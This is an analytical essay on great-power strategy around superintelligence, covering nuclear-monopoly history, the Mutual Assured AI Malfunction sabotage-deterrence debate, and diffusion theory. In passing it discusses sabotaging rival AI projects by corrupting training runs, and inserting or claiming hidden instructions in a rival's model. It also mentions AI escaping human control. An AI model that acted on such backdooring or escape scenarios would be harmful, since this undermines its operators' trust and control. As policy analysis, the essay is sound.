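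The leader also faces a trade-off between making its threat frightening and making its promises believable. If its AI can disarm the rival's nuclear forces, the threat is terrifying, but the rival has no way to punish a broken promise. If those forces would survive, the rival can accept second place in AI more safely, but it also has less reason to give in. The leader might do better by deliberately leaving the rival some protection, such as its missile submarines or a share in running the most powerful systems, but it would then give up part of the superiority that made the rival willing to negotiate.

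A demand that binds both sides would be easier for a rival to accept. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual one. This is still compellence, but because the stronger state also slows down, the rival doesn't have to trust its goodwill forever. What little the two governments have agreed so far is also mutual. jacquesthibs reports that President Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" for AI the day after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026. China's account of the meeting gives few details.

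### The American atomic monopoly

The closest historical test came between August 1945 and August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. It had destroyed two cities with them, so the Soviet government knew what they could do. The American government wanted, among other things, to prevent a Soviet bomb.

The United States offered the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the mines onwards, and would inspect all countries. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the control system was working.

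Soviet diplomats proposed the opposite order, in which all states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the controls. Each government was asking the other to give up its main source of security first. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted at the end of the year, ten members supported the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet support, the plan had no prospect of taking effect.

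The plan failed largely for lack of trust. It would have required the Soviet Union to open its closed society to foreign inspectors and stop its own research while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Countries friendly to the United States held most of the votes in the United Nations, so the proposed authority looked to Soviet leaders like an American one. Henry Stimson, the retiring Secretary of War, had warned President Truman in September 1945 that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only make the Soviet leaders more suspicious.

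Truman never backed the offer with an ultimatum, so the episode shows only what superiority achieves without an explicit threat. In articles and speeches between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should make such a threat, using its monopoly to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control, even at the risk of war. He expected the Soviet leaders to give way, but said in a 1959 BBC interview that he had been prepared for them to refuse, because "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called."

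Russell argued, much as the modern proposals do, that a short-lived monopoly offers one chance to put a dangerous technology under common control, and that the rival should prefer common control to a war it would lose. Nobody can know whether an ultimatum would have worked, but the Soviet leaders' behaviour suggests that they would have been hard to frighten, or at least determined not to look frightened. Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to scare people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. At the time he was spending enormous sums to get one, through a crash programme he had put under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, within two weeks of Hiroshima.

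A government that learns it is far behind in a decisive technology can either submit or hurry to catch up. The Soviet Union hurried, so the American nuclear monopoly sped up the Soviet weapons programme, which the Americans most wanted to prevent.

The Berlin blockade tested the monopoly more directly. In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals into the Western sectors of the city. The following month Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber used on Hiroshima, to Britain. Newspapers understood the implied threat, though nobody had modified these particular planes to carry atomic weapons. The blockade continued until May 1949, when Stalin called it off after the Western airlift had proved able to supply the city through a winter. Soviet forces never shot at the transport aircraft, perhaps partly because they feared the bomb. If so, the monopoly helped to deter a wider war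 but didn't compel the Soviet Union to reopen the roads.

### How much the small stockpile explains

The United States also chose not to destroy the Soviet programme by force, though for much of the period it probably couldn't have. *The Origins of Overkill* (Rosenberg 1983) puts the American stockpile at two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, thirteen in July 1947 and fifty in July 1948. None was ready for use, because a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Through 1948 the air force had only about thirty bombers able to drop them, all based in New Mexico.

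It was also unclear whether a larger attack would succeed. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They concluded that it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet government could therefore use its army to retaliate before it had an atomic bomb.

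American officials also thought they had more time than they did. In 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, almost four years earlier. The argument for using a lead before it disappears can persuade a government only if it knows when the lead will disappear.

The shortage of bombs therefore explains much of the American restraint up to 1948. Stalin's remark about weak nerves was partly bravado, but he was right that the American arsenal couldn't yet decide a war. The shortage explains less of the restraint that followed. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand warheads and the Soviet Union perhaps a tenth as many, yet Truman and Eisenhower still did not demand that the Soviet Union disarm. By then Soviet bombs could have reached Western Europe, and both presidents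 recoiled from the killing in a war.

A leader in AI might avoid the problem of having too few weapons, since software is easy to copy and Aschenbrenner forecasts that robot factories would produce weapons by the million. But more weapons would not have saved the Baruch Plan. If the United States had owned a thousand bombs in 1946, Soviet leaders would have been more afraid of refusing the plan and also more afraid of what would happen to them after they agreed.

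### What the record of nuclear threats shows

One monopoly is a small sample, so political scientists have looked for patterns across more cases. Two studies in a 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* seem to disagree.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied about 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 on which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. They counted a threat as successful if the target gave in without serious fighting. States with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and states without them about 32 percent. Nuclear powers may make more ambitious demands, so the gap doesn't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. But after accounting for other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons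 helped.

They explain this by arguing that a threat is more effective when the threatener could simply take the thing in dispute and would suffer little from carrying out the threat. Nuclear weapons do badly on both counts, because they are poor tools for capturing territory and any state that used one would face a huge political backlash.

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig (2013) studied the 20 crises between 1945 and 2001 in which nuclear-armed states faced each other. Kroenig looked at each pair of opponents from both sides, which gave 52 observations. The state with more warheads achieved its basic goals about 54 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for the state with fewer. Kroenig's explanation is that a crisis is a contest in taking risks. Both sides would suffer terribly in a nuclear war, but the one that would suffer less can take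 slightly more risk.

The findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measure different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, and count only explicit demands. Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones, and counts any crisis in which a state got what it wanted, including by defending what it already had. Nuclear weapons might add little to most demands but still help the better-armed side in a crisis between two nuclear powers. Kroenig's 52 observations are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each pair appears twice and a crisis with several participants supplies several pairs. The United States was the superior side in many of them, so the effect of its warheads is hard to separate from that of its other sources of power.

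Neither dataset contains a superiority like the one Aschenbrenner describes. In Kroenig's cases, the United States had roughly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union was much further ahead of China during their 1969 border war. In both cases the leader still had to worry about losing cities. The trend might continue as the gap grows, or it might change once the weaker side can't retaliate at all. We can't tell which from Kroenig's data, because every state in the sample had nuclear weapons.

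Sechser and Fuhrmann's data are a closer match in one respect, since many targets had no nuclear weapons and couldn't reply in kind. The countries threatening them often failed anyway, which counts against the idea that helplessness alone makes a target obey. But a nuclear threat over a minor dispute is hard to believe, and a threat based on an AI-made capability might be different. If the capability could shut down a rival's laboratories easily and with few deaths, its holder would lose much less by carrying out the threat than a nuclear state would. The holder would still struggle to seize what is in dispute, because the knowledge of how to build AGI is in the heads of thousands of engineers.

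Both datasets also leave out cases in which a weak state gives in without being threatened because it can guess what would happen otherwise. These cases produce no demand or crisis to record. Superiority that was obvious to everyone would probably work mostly in this way, so the success rate of explicit threats may understate what such superiority could achieve.

The demands in these cases were also smaller than the one in the AI proposals. The opponent was asked to withdraw some missiles or call off an attack, not to accept permanent inferiority. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had the stronger forces and won, but it still promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to remove its missiles from Turkey. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly warned an American negotiator afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. Within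 about ten years, the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles.

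## The case for threatening to sabotage any rival who comes close

The Soviet Union could respond to its defeat over Cuba by building more missiles. A government whose rival reached superintelligence first might never get a chance to recover, so it has a reason to interfere before the rival succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues based Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), their March 2025 theory of deterrence by sabotage, on this reasoning. They named it after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

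Under MAIM, the states that are behind threaten the leader with sabotage, whereas in Aschenbrenner's plan the leader uses superintelligence to frighten the states behind it. The threat relies on spies, malicious software and missiles that these states already have, and they have to make it before superintelligence exists. If it works, no state gets a decisive capability of its own.

Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the proposal into a forecast and advice. The forecast is that threats or attacks will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The advice is that governments should try to bring this standoff about and keep it stable while the United States and China develop AI slowly together. Someone could believe the forecast without liking the advice.

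### Why a rival's project is frightening either way

A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has two outcomes to fear. The rival might lose control of the AI, which could then threaten everyone, or it might keep control and use the AI to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that both outcomes endanger the watching government's survival, so it will try to disable the project without waiting to see which one occurs.

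Progress in AI safety doesn't remove this motive. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed the American government would reassure people who worry about rogue AI, but it might frighten the Chinese government even more. Promises don't help much either. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, that American assurances of peaceful intentions would not reassure Russia. A rival that expected to stay close behind would have less to fear, because the danger comes from the gap in capability between the two states.

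The threatened sabotage varies in severity. A government would start with espionage, to learn how far the rival had got. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, so that months of computing produced a defective model. Open cyberattacks on data centres, or on their power and cooling, would be more serious, and physical strikes more serious still. Delaney's list also includes assassinating leading researchers and, at the extreme, exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to damage electronics across the continent. Delaney thinks the likelihood of an action falls steeply as its severity rises.

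Hendrycks and colleagues want to make the threat of sabotage as predictable as possible. Governments would tell one another which AI projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond at each stage, so that nobody mistook an attack on a training run for the start of a general war. They would avoid fortifying their data centres heavily, because a state that was losing its ability to sabotage a rival's project might attack while it still could. Eventually they would let one another verify where AI chips are and inspect data centres with the help of AI.

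Delaney adds that anyone who wants MAIM to work should put data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. The second recommendation is in tension with Hendrycks and colleagues' aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because if Chinese intelligence can get into a laboratory's computers, others may be able to as well.

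### Sabotage compared with nuclear retaliation

Under mutual assured destruction, a state can own thousands of warheads, and its rival retaliates only if the state fires them. Under MAIM, the rival attacks earlier, to prevent the state from building the capability. Nuclear retaliation deters by punishment, threatening harm that outweighs the gain from an action, while MAIM deters mainly by denial, convincing the state that the action will fail.

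In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including an unmistakable trigger, certainty about who attacked, and forces that survive the first blow. They think MAIM either lacks these features or can't be relied on to have them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard. They argue that a saboteur doesn't need forces that survive a first blow, because it strikes first, and that the damage to a training run is the same whether or not the victim knows who caused it.

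That reply seems right, but relying on denial creates another problem. Soon after the proposal appeared, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr pointed out that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged. If the sabotage has even a one-in-five chance of failing, continuing looks better than stopping, unless continuing is expensive. Large AI projects are expensive, but their data centres also earn money from ordinary customers, so the attempt could cost a government much less than the full price.

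Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what kind of state they faced. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage, but it makes MAIM sound more like a long campaign of obstruction than like deterrence, where a successful threat never has to be carried out.

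Supporters of MAIM also compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison leaves out the main danger, nuclear retaliation. China in the early 1960s may be a better precedent, since it was at least a major power. American officials discussed destroying its nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and sounded out the Soviet Union about helping. They decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with a nuclear weapon. But nobody in Washington thought a Chinese bomb would end American independence, whereas supporters of MAIM assume a government would fear roughly that from a rival's superintelligence.

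### How the case for racing becomes a case for attacking

*The Manhattan Trap*, which appeared shortly before the MAIM proposal, reaches a similar conclusion by accepting the premise behind the race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true and governments understand it, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might risk a limited war to stop it. They would have to act before the project succeeded, because they could not resist afterwards.

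According to the paper, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. It might hide the project, but enormous data centres, power supplies and a large staff are hard to conceal. Or its rivals might believe they had a good chance of winning. They would believe this only if the race were very close, and the leader would then have no time to spare for safety, although advocates of racing often promise that a lead will provide that time.

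Better security doesn't solve the leader's problem. If rivals can steal the research, they can keep up and the expensive race achieves little, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack. Strict security would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, making it easier to destroy.

The paper gives an example of why a government might race anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will race. But the example leaves out the danger of attack that the paper describes. If racing also carried about an 11 percent chance of a war that the leaders considered equally bad, it would no longer be the safer choice.

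*The Manhattan Trap* therefore calls the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to race. To adapt the paper's illustrative numbers, suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is greater than one in nine.

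This optimistic result depends on the low value of racing alone. A government that expected to win without a war, keep control of its AI and remain a democracy might value that outcome at more than 10, and it would then race whatever the other side did. A believable threat of sabotage could lower that value again, so MAIM might create the trust dilemma that the paper assumes already exists.

### When would an attack look worthwhile?

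A government deciding whether to attack has to compare the expected loss from attacking with the chance of later subjugation, multiplied by how bad subjugation would be. Suppose it counts subjugation as a loss of 100. A missile attack on the rival's data centres would bring a certain loss of 5 and a 15 percent chance of a war that also counts as 100, for an expected loss of 20. If the attack removed the danger completely, it would be worthwhile once the chance of subjugation passed 20 percent. If it only halved the danger, because the rival could rebuild, the chance would have to pass 40 percent.

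Cyberattacks become attractive at a much lower chance of subjugation. One that does 2 units of harm to the attacker and removes only a quarter of the danger is worthwhile once that chance passes 8 percent.

The answer also depends on how bad the government considers nuclear war compared with subjugation. If it considers war three times as bad, the expected harm from the missile attack rises to 50. An attack that halved the danger of subjugation would then prevent as much harm as it was expected to cause only if subjugation were otherwise certain. Much of the disagreement about whether China would attack American data centres is about this comparison, and outsiders can only guess how Chinese leaders would make it.

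The government could also wait and attack only if the danger turned out to be real. Suppose it sees a 40 percent chance of subjugation, which it counts as a loss of 100, and an attack would remove the danger completely at a loss of 20. If it has an 80 percent chance of recognising the danger in time, the expected loss from waiting is 14.4, so it should wait. If that chance is only 50 percent, the expected loss is 24, so it should attack now. This is the best argument for the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, because a state that trusts its own warning system can wait.

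### A false belief can be enough

All these calculations use the government's estimate of the chance of subjugation, which may be wrong. Suppose the real chance is 2 percent, but the government thinks it is 50 percent. The government would order the missile attack even if it only halved that chance, accepting an expected loss of 20 for a real benefit of 1.

Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is about how to discourage attacks on AI projects by protecting them, threatening retaliation or reassuring rivals. Mueller thinks the risk of war depends more on what leaders believe about AGI, and about how close their rivals are to building it, than on the actual rate of progress, so even a groundless fear could lead to an attack.

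Mueller therefore advises the leading state to "avoid overselling" what AGI could do for its armed forces. That will be difficult in the United States, because AI companies influence public expectations more than the government does, and they attract investment by promising a great deal. People who want public money for a race also have an incentive to make big promises. The more convincingly they tell Congress that superintelligence means total dominance, the more reason they give the Chinese government to stop the United States from building it.

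*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about the days after AGI appears. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, even though it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is only weak evidence that the belief affected what they recommended, since people who favour aggressive responses may also be more inclined to believe in first-mover advantages.

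Beliefs can also make an attack less likely. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it can, and put the technology to better use, in which case it would want the American laboratories to keep working. Russia has less to gain from this because it has little prospect of competing in AI. A state outside the race may therefore be the most dangerous saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a state might even prefer a preventive war if it could neither steal the best models nor disrupt them.

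### Is there a decisive lead to prevent?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would lead to world domination. When they wrote in 2025, China was only about six months behind the United States, and AI was improving at a fairly steady pace. China could probably steal the best American models. They also think nuclear states could protect their forces well enough to retaliate. If no decisive lead is coming, rivals don't need to threaten sabotage to prevent one.

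Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of a few months could suddenly become much larger. They focus on what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. A state that started one slightly before its rivals might make years' worth of progress before they could respond. Governments can't base their security on the hope that this won't happen, especially when most of the leading companies are planning for it.

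Mazarr takes the opposite view in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written in early 2026. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others. New discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still have to make the products, so no single moment would put one state at another's mercy. Mazarr also cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and consider wide use at least as important as having the best model.

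Such views can change quickly. The Chinese party journal *Qiushi* published its warning about an intelligence explosion in November 2026, several months after Mazarr's essay. The warning was more about AI escaping human control than about American domination, but under MAIM either fear is a reason for sabotage.

### Red lines and warning time

Even a government that believed in the danger would have to decide when to act. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI projects grow gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", in which the leader can keep taking steps, each too small to justify an attack, until it is too late.

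Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, but they deny that deterrence needs an exact one. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on U.S. infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Delaney's example is that Russian pilots would probably fly more aggressively near NATO territory if Russia knew that nobody would ever shoot one of its aircraft down.

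These vague threats work, but they involve events that everyone would notice, such as a power cut or an aircraft crossing a border. The automation of research is harder to see. A laboratory might give AI a tenth of its research one year and half the next, keeping a few people to approve the results. Its managers could honestly disagree about whether the work was fully autonomous, and a foreign spy would know less than they did.

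Rivals might also have little time to act. David Abecassis says in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that rivals can stop a project only if they can monitor its progress and act before it produces AI smarter than people. He thinks a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time. They add that if it did turn out to be too quick, inspections could help states enforce an earlier red line.

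MAIM therefore depends on progress being neither so fast that rivals won't notice in time nor so slow that they can keep up and have no need to attack. Delaney thinks a period of months to years would probably give China time to respond while still leaving it with something to fear.

Mazarr worries about how governments would behave during that time. In their earlier essay, he and his fellow RAND researchers Rehman and Mueller predicted that each side would watch the other's AI with something close to paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause a war, but blame the race to superintelligence for this, and say that MAIM's communication and inspections would reduce the risk. Their argument is persuasive about inspections but less so about public threats of sabotage, which could make a nervous government more suspicious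 of every fault in its own data centres.

### Could sabotage stop a determined project?

Today's largest AI projects are fairly easy targets. They need billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in enormous buildings that are difficult to put underground because they produce so much heat. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A leader could fix some of these weaknesses, but the work would slow it down while its rivals caught up.

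Mazarr, however, says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mueller also thinks the American AI industry would be hard to attack effectively, because it is spread over many sites and several companies. An attacker might need to destroy only the few largest data centres to stop the most advanced project. But the developer could move its work to other data centres, and may learn to train a model across many smaller sites, as Wildeford and Delaney expect.

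A saboteur might do better by attacking the developer's confidence in its model. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden instructions into an American model, or just claim to have done so, and the American government might be afraid to use the model for anything military. The claim would be very easy to make and very hard to disprove, although people will stop believing a government that makes such claims too often.

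Sabotage that only delayed a project might still be worthwhile for a state that needed time to catch up or negotiate, but it would be worth much less to a state with no project of its own and nobody to negotiate with. The victim might also respond by expanding its project and hiding it more carefully, as Saddam Hussein's government did with its nuclear weapons work after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

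### Deterring the saboteur

The strongest objection to MAIM may be that the leader can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider this before it attacked an American data centre, especially with missiles. Its leaders might prefer the risk of being dominated later to an immediate risk of nuclear war.

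Hendrycks and Khoja use essentially the same American threat as evidence that deterrence can work without exact red lines. But the example could also count against their case, because if a vague nuclear threat has protected the power grid, a similar threat might deter China from sabotaging data centres.

The leader would still have trouble choosing a punishment. Destroying a Chinese data centre in return for an American one might not bother China much if the American project was far ahead. Mueller compares this to a chess player who is happy to lose a rook in exchange for the opponent's queen. To deter the attack, the United States would have to threaten something worse, and China might not believe the threat.

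China could also try to hide its responsibility. Mueller notes that threats of retaliation are hard to use against an attacker who expects to stay anonymous, but that attacks small enough to conceal may not achieve much. Secret sabotage is therefore the most likely kind, even though it has the least chance of stopping a large project.

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative American strategy of promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, protecting the data centres, and keeping rivals uncertain about the state of the project. They admit that it is risky, but say it isn't obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. By the earlier calculation, it would make attacking less effective and more dangerous for a rival, but the secrecy would also make waiting more dangerous. A rival that believed the threat of retaliation would probably hold back, though one that was already desperate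 might attack sooner.

Delaney estimates the probability of the whole forecast, with China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it will attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The probability of all three is therefore about 25 percent.

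The same numbers imply a 42 percent chance that China attacks with that much effect, and about a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States doesn't back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who shares them should worry about that 17 percent, which includes the paths to a major war. The method is also rather poorly suited to deterrence, because Delaney's second step requires an attack, which a perfectly effective threat would prevent.

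### Protection instead of threats

In 2026 RAND researchers proposed alternatives to MAIM that would make AI projects harder to attack. Under Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would also disperse and protect its data centres, improve its intelligence about the other, and keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, since peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry, and for ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals develop them. It doesn't propose to win the race or slow it down.

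Protecting data centres is the better policy if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual. Nobody could take over suddenly, so a state would lose little by letting its rival's data centres become invulnerable. But if an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into a decisive one within months, protection would leave the trailing state with no way to stop its rival. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja expect a secretive, heavily fortified race to cause panic.

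The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) reports that the two governments' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The governments could use it to explain which projects would provoke sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues want, or to promise not to attack any, as Mazarr wants. They could not do both, because a believable promise not to attack AI projects would remove the threat that MAIM depends on.

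## The case that advantage comes only from long and wide use

Decisive acts, threats and sabotage are worth planning for only if a lead in AI can quickly give a country power over others. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, expects this to take decades, and thinks the country that gains most may not be the one that makes the breakthrough.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

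In the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding studied industrial revolutions to see why some countries overtook others. He argues that the winner was whichever country spread a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, wherever that technology was invented. This differs from a common explanation, that the winners invented and dominated the most important new industries.

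According to the theory, these technologies improve for decades and people find uses for them in nearly every industry, but most of the benefit comes only after firms have new machines, new ways of organising work, and staff who understand the technology. Some countries make these changes faster than others. Ding thinks the main reason is how many ordinary engineers they train, because each firm needs someone who can fit the technology to its own business. The country that adapts best grows faster than its rivals for a long time, and its larger economy eventually supports stronger armed forces.

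Electricity is the standard example. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, trace it to a cluster of inventions that included the dynamo a Belgian built in Paris in 1871 and the steam turbine generator a British engineer built in 1884. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the horsepower in American factories. By 1919 they supplied 55 percent, but the full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s.

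Factory owners had a good reason to adopt electric power slowly. Replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor saved them very little, because the motor still drove every machine through the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. German manufacturers adopted electric power about as quickly as American ones, and electricity's share of German manufacturing horsepower rose from 20 percent in 1907 to 76 percent in 1933. But the Germans fitted it into their factories less efficiently, and their productivity remained lower.

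The timing of electrification's effect in the United States is clearer than the size of its effect elsewhere. Ding and Dafoe mention a study of five industrial countries by Ristuccia and Solomou that questioned whether electrification had raised productivity as much as people think. A later study by Petralia, which counted patents instead of electricity use, found a general boost.

### Death rays and telephones

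Ding and Dafoe extend the theory to armed forces. In the late nineteenth century, many people expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. The inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch and so bring peace to the world. In the 1930s the British Air Ministry, worried by rumours of a German death ray, asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to investigate. He thought a death ray unlikely and preferred to work on radio detection, which led to radar.

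The useful applications were mostly less dramatic. Electricity gave armed forces the telegraph, searchlights, radio, and instruments that let all of a battleship's heavy guns fire together. It also helped factories make far more weapons. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were producing 30,000 a year.

Even a plainly useful application could meet resistance. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

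Russia was an early leader in a few military uses of electricity. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 it jammed the radios of Japanese battleships. But it had no leading electrical companies and few trained electricians, and it depended on foreign suppliers for critical parts. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only twenty-five telephones. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans knew their marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

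A poor country might do badly with any new technology, so Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, which have far fewer uses than electricity. Russia had eighteen diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best of them matched foreign ones. This suggests that Russia's trouble with electricity wasn't due only to general backwardness. But the comparison covers only two countries, and the submarine fleet also had electrical problems when war cut off its supply of German engines.

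### The diffusion marathon

Ding applied the theory to AI policy in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). American national security officials tend to imagine a sprint to AGI that one country will win within a few years. Ding thinks the United States should prepare instead for a "diffusion marathon". In a South China Morning Post interview, *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding said that this marathon would last decades and had no obvious finish line. Success depends on whether a country can get AI out of its leading laboratories and into small and medium-sized businesses in Iowa or the inland Chinese province of Qinghai.

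It isn't clear whether the United States or China is ahead. Ding told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the United States was better placed because it had more institutions able to train ordinary AI engineers and because many Chinese companies still didn't use cloud computing. By 2026, Ding thought the Trump administration had done much more to damage this advantage than to help it. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, agrees that wide use matters most but thinks China is doing very well at it. More than 100 million people use ByteDance's chatbot each day, and China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations.

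Ding mostly counts the things that make adoption possible, while Graylin counts products already in use. Both could be right. But if people who share the theory can't agree on who is ahead, a government trying to follow it will have trouble telling whether its policy is working.

### Why AGI would not be like a bomb test

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about AGI itself in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and because the bomb immediately affected the war and world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI would have neither property.

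Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Some prominent commentators called it AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such disagreements to continue as models improve, because an AI's effect on the world depends on more than its test results. Companies must also build good products with it, workers must learn to use them, organisations must change their procedures, and the law must allow these uses. An AI might be extremely good at medicine, but it can't replace a medical researcher if nobody will let it run large experiments on patients.

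On this view, a lead of a few months is worth very little if adoption takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones. They didn't think anyone could keep the important knowledge secret for long, because hundreds of thousands of AI specialists worked in private companies.

The contrast with the bomb is somewhat overstated. The bomb clearly worked in 1945, but factories, air crews and planners needed years to turn the small early American stockpile into a dependable military force. This strengthens the general argument that advantage comes from widespread adoption over time, but it makes the bomb a weaker contrast to AI.

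Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI for another essay. They also admit that they could be wrong about AI speeding up its own improvement, which might produce some sudden effects. These are large exceptions, because people who expect a decisive advantage mostly expect it to come from one or both. Ding (2023) similarly testified to the US Senate that the argument was about economic competition and had "less bearing on other channels" between AI and national security. The claim that advantage comes *only* from long and wide use therefore goes further than its best-known supporters do.

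### From an idea to military power

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes how a new weapon usually develops. Someone notices a problem on the battlefield and has an idea for solving it. Scientists check that the idea is physically sound, engineers build a prototype, testers find out whether it works, and factories produce it in quantity. Soldiers then discover what is wrong with it, and the process starts again. The P-51 Mustang, for instance, became a great fighter only after pilots complained about its range and performance at altitude and engineers gave it a better engine.

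Lavelle thinks AGI would make ideas plentiful, so the scarce resources would be laboratories, test ranges and production lines. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, similarly argues that AGI would have no military effect until somebody connected it to hardware or infrastructure.

The process may not take decades. Lavelle thinks AGI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks, and wants the United States to prepare by building flexible factories and fast communications now. A country that had done so might turn an AI breakthrough into weapons much faster than one that hadn't, so physical bottlenecks could make a sudden lead larger.

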